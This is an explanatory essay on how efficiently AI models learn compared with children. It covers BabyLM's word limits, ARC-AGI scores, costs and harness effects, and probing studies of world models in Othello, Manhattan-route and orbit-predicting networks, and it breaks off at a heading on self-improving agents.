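A child learns to talk from far less language than a model is trained on. Entrants in BabyLM, a yearly research challenge that began in 2023, train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger amount is roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens come to about a trillion words, 10,000 times that amount, and newer models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens.

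Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have some 2 million fibres that each carry about one byte per second, for a total of 1.2 × 10^14 bytes. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each processes 9 × 10^13 bytes, about three-quarters as much.

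The ranking depends on what one counts. Zheng and Meister's figures for human throughput give two further comparisons.

| What is counted | Child by age four | Model trained on 30 trillion tokens | Which has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Up to 30 million | About 20 trillion | The model, by over 600,000 times |
| Raw data, using LeCun's rate for the optic nerves | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes | 9 × 10^13 bytes | The child, slightly |
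| Raw data, at 100 million bits per second for each eye | 1.4 × 10^15 bytes | 9 × 10^13 bytes | The child, by about 16 times |
| Information, at 10 bits per second for the child and 1 bit per character for the model | 7 × 10^7 bytes | 10^13 bytes | The model, by over 100,000 times |

None of these counts measures how much of the data a learner can use. Raw visual data is very repetitive, because the view of a room hardly changes from moment to moment. Text contains what someone decided was worth writing down. A child born blind receives almost none of the visual data in the table but still learns to speak and reason, so the amount of visual data can't be what makes a child intelligent.

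Prior experience makes such comparisons even harder. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving car company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more data. But the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and started with a brain shaped by evolution. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for both experience and built-in knowledge, but nobody knows how to convert what evolution supplied into a number of tokens. If we count only language, today's models learn very inefficiently.

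The BabyLM challenge tests how much of that inefficiency is unavoidable. In the first round, the winning entries scored higher than models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's own tests, which covered grammar and other language skills. A model can therefore learn a good deal of English from about as many words as a child hears. The tests did not include writing a working computer program or explaining a legal contract, and no BabyLM entry can do as wide a range of tasks as a large commercial model.

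The kind of language that children hear doesn't seem to be the explanation. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on speech to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar. Adding pictures has not helped much either. In 2024 no entry in the text-and-image track beat the organisers' baseline models. The image result is only weak evidence against LeCun, because captioned pictures are a poor substitute for moving around and handling things.

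The challenge limits how many words entrants can train on. They may go through the text ten times, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains, and use as much computation as they like on each pass. In 2024 the organisers reported a strong relationship between training compute and average scores, so extra computation still helped when the amount of text was fixed. The best entries that year also changed the training method, combining next-token prediction with filling in hidden words.

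In 2025, the winner on language tests in the 10-million-word track was trained only to fill in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed as training went on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese, which will test whether methods developed on English also work for other languages.

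## ARC-AGI: a test of learning new tasks from few examples

BabyLM limits how much text a model may train on, but entrants know in advance that the test will be about language. Chollet wanted a test whose tasks developers could not prepare for, because practice data or built-in knowledge can produce skill at any known task. In 2019, he published his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, along with a set of puzzles meant to be new to whoever attempts them. People now call the set ARC-AGI-1, after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a person's range of abilities.

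Each puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles that count towards the official score are not public. Solving a puzzle takes only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, how to count and what symmetry looks like.

In one published puzzle, each example is a pair of grids. The first grid has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. The second is identical except that the black squares inside the loops are yellow. Squares beside a line that doesn't close stay black. After seeing a few such pairs, the solver receives a new grid of green lines and has to produce the matching second grid, with every square correct.

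### Buying a score with search

The early successes came from brute-force program search. A programmer writes a list of simple operations on grids, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring, and the computer tries every sequence of them up to some length. It keeps the sequences that turn every example input into the right output, then applies one of them to the test grid. With 100 operations there are 100 million sequences of four steps, and each further step multiplies the number by 100.

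A program of this kind won the first public competition in 2020 by solving about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. All the entries together solved 49 per cent. Chollet regarded this as a flaw in the test, since enough search could solve about half the puzzles without much learning. Language models did far worse. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024 despite being trained with vastly more compute.

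In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, tested it at two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives the scores on the hidden puzzles. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, highlighted the scores on 400 public puzzles.

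| o3 preview | Hidden puzzles | Public puzzles | Cost per puzzle, first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 75.7% | 82.8% | About $17 |
| High compute (172 times as much) | 87.5% | 91.5% | About $3,000 |

The extra compute roughly halved the failures on both sets, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent of the hidden puzzles and from 17.2 to 8.5 per cent of the public ones. The model was the same, so the gain came from processing alone, but it took more than seven doublings of compute. At the high setting, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, which would take someone about six months to read at sixteen hours a day.

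BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize later raised its cost estimate for the high setting to perhaps $30,000 a puzzle. If the same tenfold correction applies to the low setting, it cost about $170 a puzzle. A person would do a puzzle for about $5.

Chollet nevertheless denied that o3 had succeeded by brute force, and its score of 75.7 per cent at the low setting supports his view. No earlier language model had come close to that score. OpenAI had changed how the model learned to reason, and the additional attempts raised a score that was already high. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, so the model was at least familiar with the format.

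A year after the preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 a puzzle. It scored slightly better than the preview for less than 1/250 of the cost, even using the first estimate of $3,000 a puzzle. Price is only a rough measure of compute because it also depends on chips and profit margins, but cheaper chips can't explain so large a drop in one year. Most of the drop must have come from models that needed less computation to find the rule.

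### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles in 2025 to make brute force less useful. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, explains that the new puzzles require several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

In May 2025 the public release of o3 scored about 3 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that this version differed from the preview OpenAI had demonstrated, and at its medium setting it scored only 53 per cent on the original puzzles. The fall from 87.5 to 3 per cent therefore reflects a different model and much less compute as well as harder puzzles.

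Scores then rose in two settings with very different budgets. In one, running a commercial model could cost dollars per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2 per cent in December 2025, at $15.72 per puzzle. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6.2 had 95.8 per cent in November.

Entrants in the yearly competition must run their systems offline, under strict limits on compute. The winning team in 2025, NVARC, scored 24 per cent at about 20 cents a puzzle. In December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85 per cent. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners, reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25 per cent using open-source AI.

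The competition is the better evidence that developers learned to get more from limited compute, because entrants could not raise their scores by running a model a thousand times on every puzzle. However, they could start from better open-source models, which someone else had paid for the compute to train.

Refinement loops spread in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies them as the year's main theme. In a refinement loop, a system proposes a rule, usually as a short program, and runs it on the examples. If an output is wrong, the system uses the error to revise the program and tries again. Because the examples include the correct outputs, the system can reject most bad rules without knowing the answer to the test grid. Brute-force search uses the same check but doesn't use the errors to guide later attempts. A refinement loop can therefore find a long program in far fewer attempts,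 if the model makes sensible revisions.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), nobody tells the system the goal or what the controls do. It has to try actions, see what changes, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones introduce new rules.

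A preview in 2025 had shown that counting finished levels would again reward brute force. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an agent that used no training and no language model. It kept a map of every screen it had seen and every action it had tried, and systematically tried the rest. The rules allowed up to 96,000 steps in a game, far more than a person would take before giving up. In its median run, the agent finished 30 of the 52 levels, more than the leading language models did.

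The full test therefore compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. A system that finishes the level in that many actions or fewer gets full marks, and otherwise its score is

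(baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 40 actions, a system that takes 80 actions scores 25 per cent and one that takes 400 actions scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. The formula penalises using more experience in the game, which is close to what Chollet meant by efficiency, but a system can do any amount of calculation between two actions without lowering its score.

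The best model at the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent after ARC Prize rescored the results in April. Later models at first did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7, and describes their failures. The models often identified what an action did in one instance but failed to infer a general rule. They mistook unfamiliar games for ones in their training data. Sometimes they finished a level without identifying why they had succeeded, and could not repeat the successful actions on the next level.

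Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent two weeks later. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score for Astra of 99.9 per cent.

### One model, two harnesses

The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. Here, it gives the model each new screen, passes the model's action to the game and determines what information the model keeps from one turn to the next.

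OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only a record of its past moves with brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

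OpenAI changed two settings, one to retain the reasoning and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the result is easy to believe, because a person who forgot every plan after each move would also think for a long time and make no progress.

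ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under both arrangements. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. The table gives the score and total cost of a run at four levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

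| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to none. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness, which it reached at maximum effort. Better memory also reduced computation, with the adapter runs using 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved under both harnesses. Much of the processing in the Standard runs apparently went into repeating work the model had already done, so those runs achieved less despite processing more.

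These results make it hard to attribute the score to the model alone, but the harness contains no information about the games' rules or goals. It only gave Astra access to its own earlier thoughts. The ability to work out an unfamiliar game must therefore come from the model, but the model can use that ability fully only if something preserves its intermediate results, so the score measures the model and harness together.

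ARC Prize considers both arrangements legitimate. The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between developers, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Chollet accepted general settings that a developer offers to all its customers, but not settings made for the benchmark.

The most widely shared comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, uses scores from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score still rose eightfold in about two months, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

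Later results also depend on how much help with memory is allowed, and this changes which company's model is better at learning new games. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with an adapter and 70.3 per cent on the Standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent. In ARC Prize's general table, GPT-6.2 leads by 100 to 97.7.

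Small systems have improved too. Tufa Labs won the competition on ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56 per cent. Its entry for an earlier prize that year used a small open-source language model that wrote Python code to play each game (ARC Prize, 2026). The competition has its own games and rules, so the score isn't directly comparable with Astra's, but the winning system ran on far less hardware.

### Learning efficiency or practice at the format

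The argument that machines are catching up with people in learning efficiency relies mainly on action counts. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected even successful systems to need much more exploration than people. Its president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra for "how efficiently it learns" in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model.

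Astra's notes also look more like understanding than trial and error. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, which controls moved them and which actions it still had to take. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. The exhaustive explorer in the preview also kept records, but it had no understanding of what the screens meant.

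The baseline is not very demanding, though. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public set. Testers sometimes gave up, and many who finished took more actions than the median. They also played without notes or tools. ARC Prize paid them about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, whereas Astra's high-effort run cost about $340 a game, averaged over the 55 games in the hidden set. The energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

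A larger problem is that action counts start from zero when the game begins, so they exclude earlier experience, which Chollet's definition includes. Astra had trained on far more text and practice problems than any of the 500 players had seen. A trained model can now learn a new ARC-AGI-3 game in fewer moves than a typical player, which is a substantial achievement, but the score doesn't measure how efficiently the model acquired that ability.

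Some of that prior training may have been practice for this kind of test. *ARC Prize 2025* found evidence of this for the older puzzles. When ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 the grids as plain digits, without mentioning ARC or any colours, the model's reasoning still matched the digits to ARC's colours. Developers can also generate new puzzles or games in the same style and train on millions of them. A model trained this way would not have seen the hidden games, but it would have learned what such games are usually like, including how their levels build on one another.

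The competition shows how much specialised training can achieve. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. This is about twelve times what o3 scored in May 2025, although the smaller model is clearly not the more generally intelligent of the two.

For the large models, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic built Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so practice on similar games may explain some of its lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that its gains were smaller on Witness, a private benchmark. ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since practice on games can improve reasoning that is useful elsewhere. Testing the same models on unfamiliar tasks, in a format no developer had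 seen, would best separate the two. One private benchmark is not enough to settle how much of the gain carries over to other tasks.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the model that brought AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra was AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games are short, their rules never change at random, and each has a definite way to win, whereas a scientist or an engineer often has to decide which problem is worth solving and may wait months to learn whether an idea worked.

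ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027. According to Faisal, the test will require systems to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

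## Orbits, street maps and board games: whether accurate predictors learn the structure behind the data

Two systems might get the same ARC-AGI score even though one uses a world model of the process that produces the data and the other uses a collection of shortcuts, each of which works for some of the training cases. Both can predict familiar data almost perfectly. Researchers have mostly studied this difference in small networks trained on games, routes and simulated planets, because they can check a network's world model only if they already know the correct one.

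### A board inside a network that had seen only moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so anyone with only a list of moves has to replay the game to know what the board looks like.

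Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. The training data didn't include the rules or show that the squares formed a grid. In new games, the model's first choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. It hadn't simply memorised games, since the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

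To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they used a method called probing:

1. Run the network on part of a game and record its activations, the numbers that its layers pass on as it calculates.
2. Train a second, much simpler network, the probe, to tell from those numbers whether each square is black, white or empty.
3. Test the probe on positions it has not seen.

The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares. A probe of the same layer in an untrained network was wrong about 26 per cent, so most of the information must have come from training.

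A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They left the list of moves as it was and let the network finish its calculation. If the network used its internal board to predict legal moves, its predictions should fit the altered board, and they did. Measured against that board, the new predictions contained an average of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the change. On boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59, which memorised sequences of moves can't explain.

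Li and colleagues had to use a small neural network as their probe because a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. This left some doubt about whether the probe was reading the board from Othello-GPT's activations or partly computing it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed most of that doubt by showing that Othello-GPT records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and that a linear probe can read the board in that form. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) that all of them learned the layout of the board.

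*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that keeps track of a changing world. Othello-GPT is at least a clear case of prediction producing more than a list of surface patterns. But that world is a game board with 64 squares and a few fixed rules, and the network needed 20 million games to learn it.

### Directions through Manhattan

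In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a street map inside networks that gave directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and built routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed the start, the destination and the compass direction of every move. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

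The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Almost every move they predicted was legal, and the first network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of intersections. Vafa and colleagues used an invented game to show why this is weak evidence that the networks had learned a map. In the game, players drop discs into seven columns that can each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

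Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. A network with a correct map should treat the two alike and score 1 on this test. They also added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen move with another legal one from which it could still reach the destination.

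| Training routes | Training tokens | Score for matching routes | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours on 10% of moves | Valid routes, detours on 75% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with imitation traffic | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Even the third network seemed to have a poor map. When Vafa and colleagues drew the streets implied by its routes, some ran in impossible directions and others had to pass over other streets. Correct routes with random mistakes added, as often as the network made them, gave a much more accurate map. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map.

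Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside that network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least nine times in ten. They also tested whether the network used this information. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it, and changed the taxi's position in the network's activations from one to the other. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then output the right move for the new position, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted a random intersection.

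The network's mistakes came mostly from losing track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can take over, and the network chooses a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of those on familiar rides but 5.4 per cent of those in the test used to draw the map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score for matching routes rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The weakened signal therefore explains much of the failure but perhaps not all of it.

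Testing a model under changed conditions is still the best way to expose shortcuts that don't show up on familiar data. But a model can fail such a test because its internal map is wrong or because it uses a good map poorly, and researchers have to examine the network to tell which.

The other two networks seem to lack a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections as reliably. Both networks had an internal compass that pointed towards the destination, and predicting shortest routes may require little else.

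The third network also had the most training data, but that is probably not the main explanation. The second had 14 times as much data as the first and far more parameters, yet did no better on matching routes or detours. Random walks show many more ways of reaching and leaving each intersection than shortest routes do. Size was not decisive either, since a random-walk network with roughly a seventeenth as many parameters succeeded on 77.5 per cent of rides with detours, compared with 63.1 per cent for the large one.

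Othello shows a similar pattern. Li and colleagues had trained one network on random games and another on championship games, and Vafa and colleagues tested both by forcing changes to their moves. The random-game network continued almost perfectly, while the championship network failed immediately. The championship collection was far smaller, which may explain part of the difference, but expert players also avoid most of the positions that random play reaches.

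### From orbits to forces

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses could not help with, such as how hard a planet pulls on the sun.

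Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would make the same step from prediction to explanation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, with 25 passes through the data. Training the network took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual rule for training compute, roughly 700 times the usual estimate for AlexNet. The network predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

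Vafa and colleagues tested how well the network learned a related task, predicting forces, from a little data. Force is a simple function of masses and distances, so a network that already represented those quantities should need few examples. The researchers trained it on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

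They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program found the correct law every time from the answers of a simpler predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

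The task may have been unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit when the sun is much heavier, so the network could hardly have learned the planets' masses from their orbits. But the resulting formula was still wrong when Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do reveal both masses.

A better objection concerns the network's design, which represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens without indicating that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring positions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers do learn a Newtonian model when a few general assumptions are built in, such as that space is smooth and that the next position depends mainly on recent ones. How much of the past the network can see also affects which model it learns. None of these assumptions is about gravity, so building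 them in did not give the network the answer. The original failure therefore shows that a great deal of data and near-perfect accuracy were not enough with that design, not that prediction can never lead to a law of force.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a test with Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Learning to predict legal moves had not made the transformer better at treating identical boards alike in a new task. When another type of network had to reproduce the board, it often produced one with some squares wrong but the right legal moves.

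These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' interventions, because a network can use an internal board to choose moves without using it to learn something else. Vafa and colleagues also mention a study that found a "bag of heuristics" inside an Othello model, or many small rules that each work in some positions. Such rules might therefore produce even the internal board. However, Beckmann and colleagues found that their street network grouped together intersections with the same legal moves and still had an accurate map, so grouping positions by their legal moves does not rule out a world model.

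### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Large language models deal with poems, games and people as well as grids and orbits, and nobody can write down the correct world model for all of that. Mancoridis and Vafa's team looked for a different sign of shallow learning, which is explaining an idea correctly but failing to use it. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

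Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this kind of failure after the fake villages of Russian legend. They argue that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand ideas in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a question about the definition will reveal the mistake. If language models misunderstand ideas in ways that people never do, a model could pass the same exam without understanding the concept.

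Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misjudged about 27 per cent of examples of it, where guessing would have got half wrong. The researchers report this as a rate of 0.55 because they double the error rate so that guessing scores 1. The models also failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to write an example, and just as often when asked to edit one.

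The experiment had no human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. These are convincing for rhyme but less so for the psychology questions, in which experts had to judge whether Reddit posts showed particular biases. Students often recite a definition and then misapply it, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter exam in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. Models that passed were only modestly more reliable on further examples.

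Some of the failures may also occur because the model has the concept but lacks a skill needed to apply it. For example, rhyme depends on sound, and a model trained on text has to infer pronunciation from spelling and from what people write about words.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some kinds of inconsistency were already disappearing. When GPT-4o judged its own examples in a separate conversation, it contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself about as rarely as o3-mini, but 39 per cent of the examples it wrote were still wrong.

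### Intermediate steps inside Claude

Probes and interventions can also help to explain how a large model reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal step that represented Texas, which they could see and manipulate, rather than a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

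*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes another intervention, on a model that normally completes "the opposite of small is" with "large". When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "antonym" with the one for "synonym", it answered "little". This is hard to explain if the model was only recalling a stored phrase, because changing a single concept made the same calculation produce a different, appropriate answer.

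This is good evidence of multi-step reasoning, but only for the prompts that Anthropic selected. Finding Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin doesn't show that the model's geography is coherent as a whole. The Manhattan networks also got individual moves right, and their problems appeared only when Vafa and colleagues compared many routes.

In a later study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations that a model could use for many purposes. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how each internal activation affects what the model goes on to write, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The researchers call this set of representations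 the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and reason with, unlike the automatic processing that controls posture or breathing.

According to *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a repost of Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A patchwork of shortcuts would need a separate shortcut for each question, so the use of a single representation for all of them is some evidence against a patchwork. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its higher-order abilities. The J-space patterns were smaller in magnitude than other representations, which suggests that magnitude is a poor guide to importance.

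The experiment doesn't show that Claude's representations are true, because a model could apply a false belief just as flexibly. Hugging Face's *J-Space* adds that the result doesn't settle whether the model has subjective experience. None of this work answers Searle's Chinese room argument, since he could regard the internal board or the representation of France as more symbols. The evidence does count against the idea that language models produce all their answers the way Block's look-up table does.

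### Newer models and human performance

People might fail several of these tests too. Kepler could predict orbits without knowing the law of force, which Newton published almost eighty years after Kepler's first laws. A network that predicts orbits without learning the law has got as far as Kepler did, though Kepler had no list of true forces to learn from. A commuter who knows one route to work may get lost at the first detour, while an experienced taxi driver would not. People's mental maps are not fully coherent either. Psychologists found in the 1970s that people tend to place San Diego west of Reno, because California is west of Nevada, although San Diego is further east. The taxi, orbit and concept studies did not test people, so they can't show how much people and models differ.

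The results for frontier models are also mixed. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true, scoring only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) asked newer language models, including Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol, to write executable formal models of games and everyday situations. The game models usually ran, but only 28 of the 134 valid ones matched the reference exactly. Most mismatches came from added rather than missing structure. The mismatches are weak evidence of misunderstanding, because two people could also describe the same game in different but equally reasonable ways.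 A language model's written description may also differ from the representation it uses to answer questions.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's probability judgments fit together, which doesn't require a single correct description. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 40 per cent, and the chance of a late train at 50 per cent if it rains and 10 per cent if it doesn't. It should then put the overall chance of a late train at 26 per cent (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1). The seven frontier models in the study differed about 4.5-fold in how consistent each model's judgments were.

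People make similar mistakes. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. So an inconsistent answer doesn't by itself distinguish a machine from a person. In the frontier models, though, persistent inconsistency was a sign that the answer was wrong, and it was tied to particular questions and unrelated to how long the model reasoned.

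## Programs and agents set to improve AI: from Eurisko to automated researchers

A system can have an accurate world model and still be unable to improve itself. The networks that learned Othello or the streets of Manhattan could not alter their own design. AlphaZero couldn't either, because researchers had fixed its learning method before it played a game. Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that can change some of their own rules or code, and more recently they have used AI agents to work on other AI models. These attempts test the claim that enough processing power lets a system improve itself.

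### Eurisko

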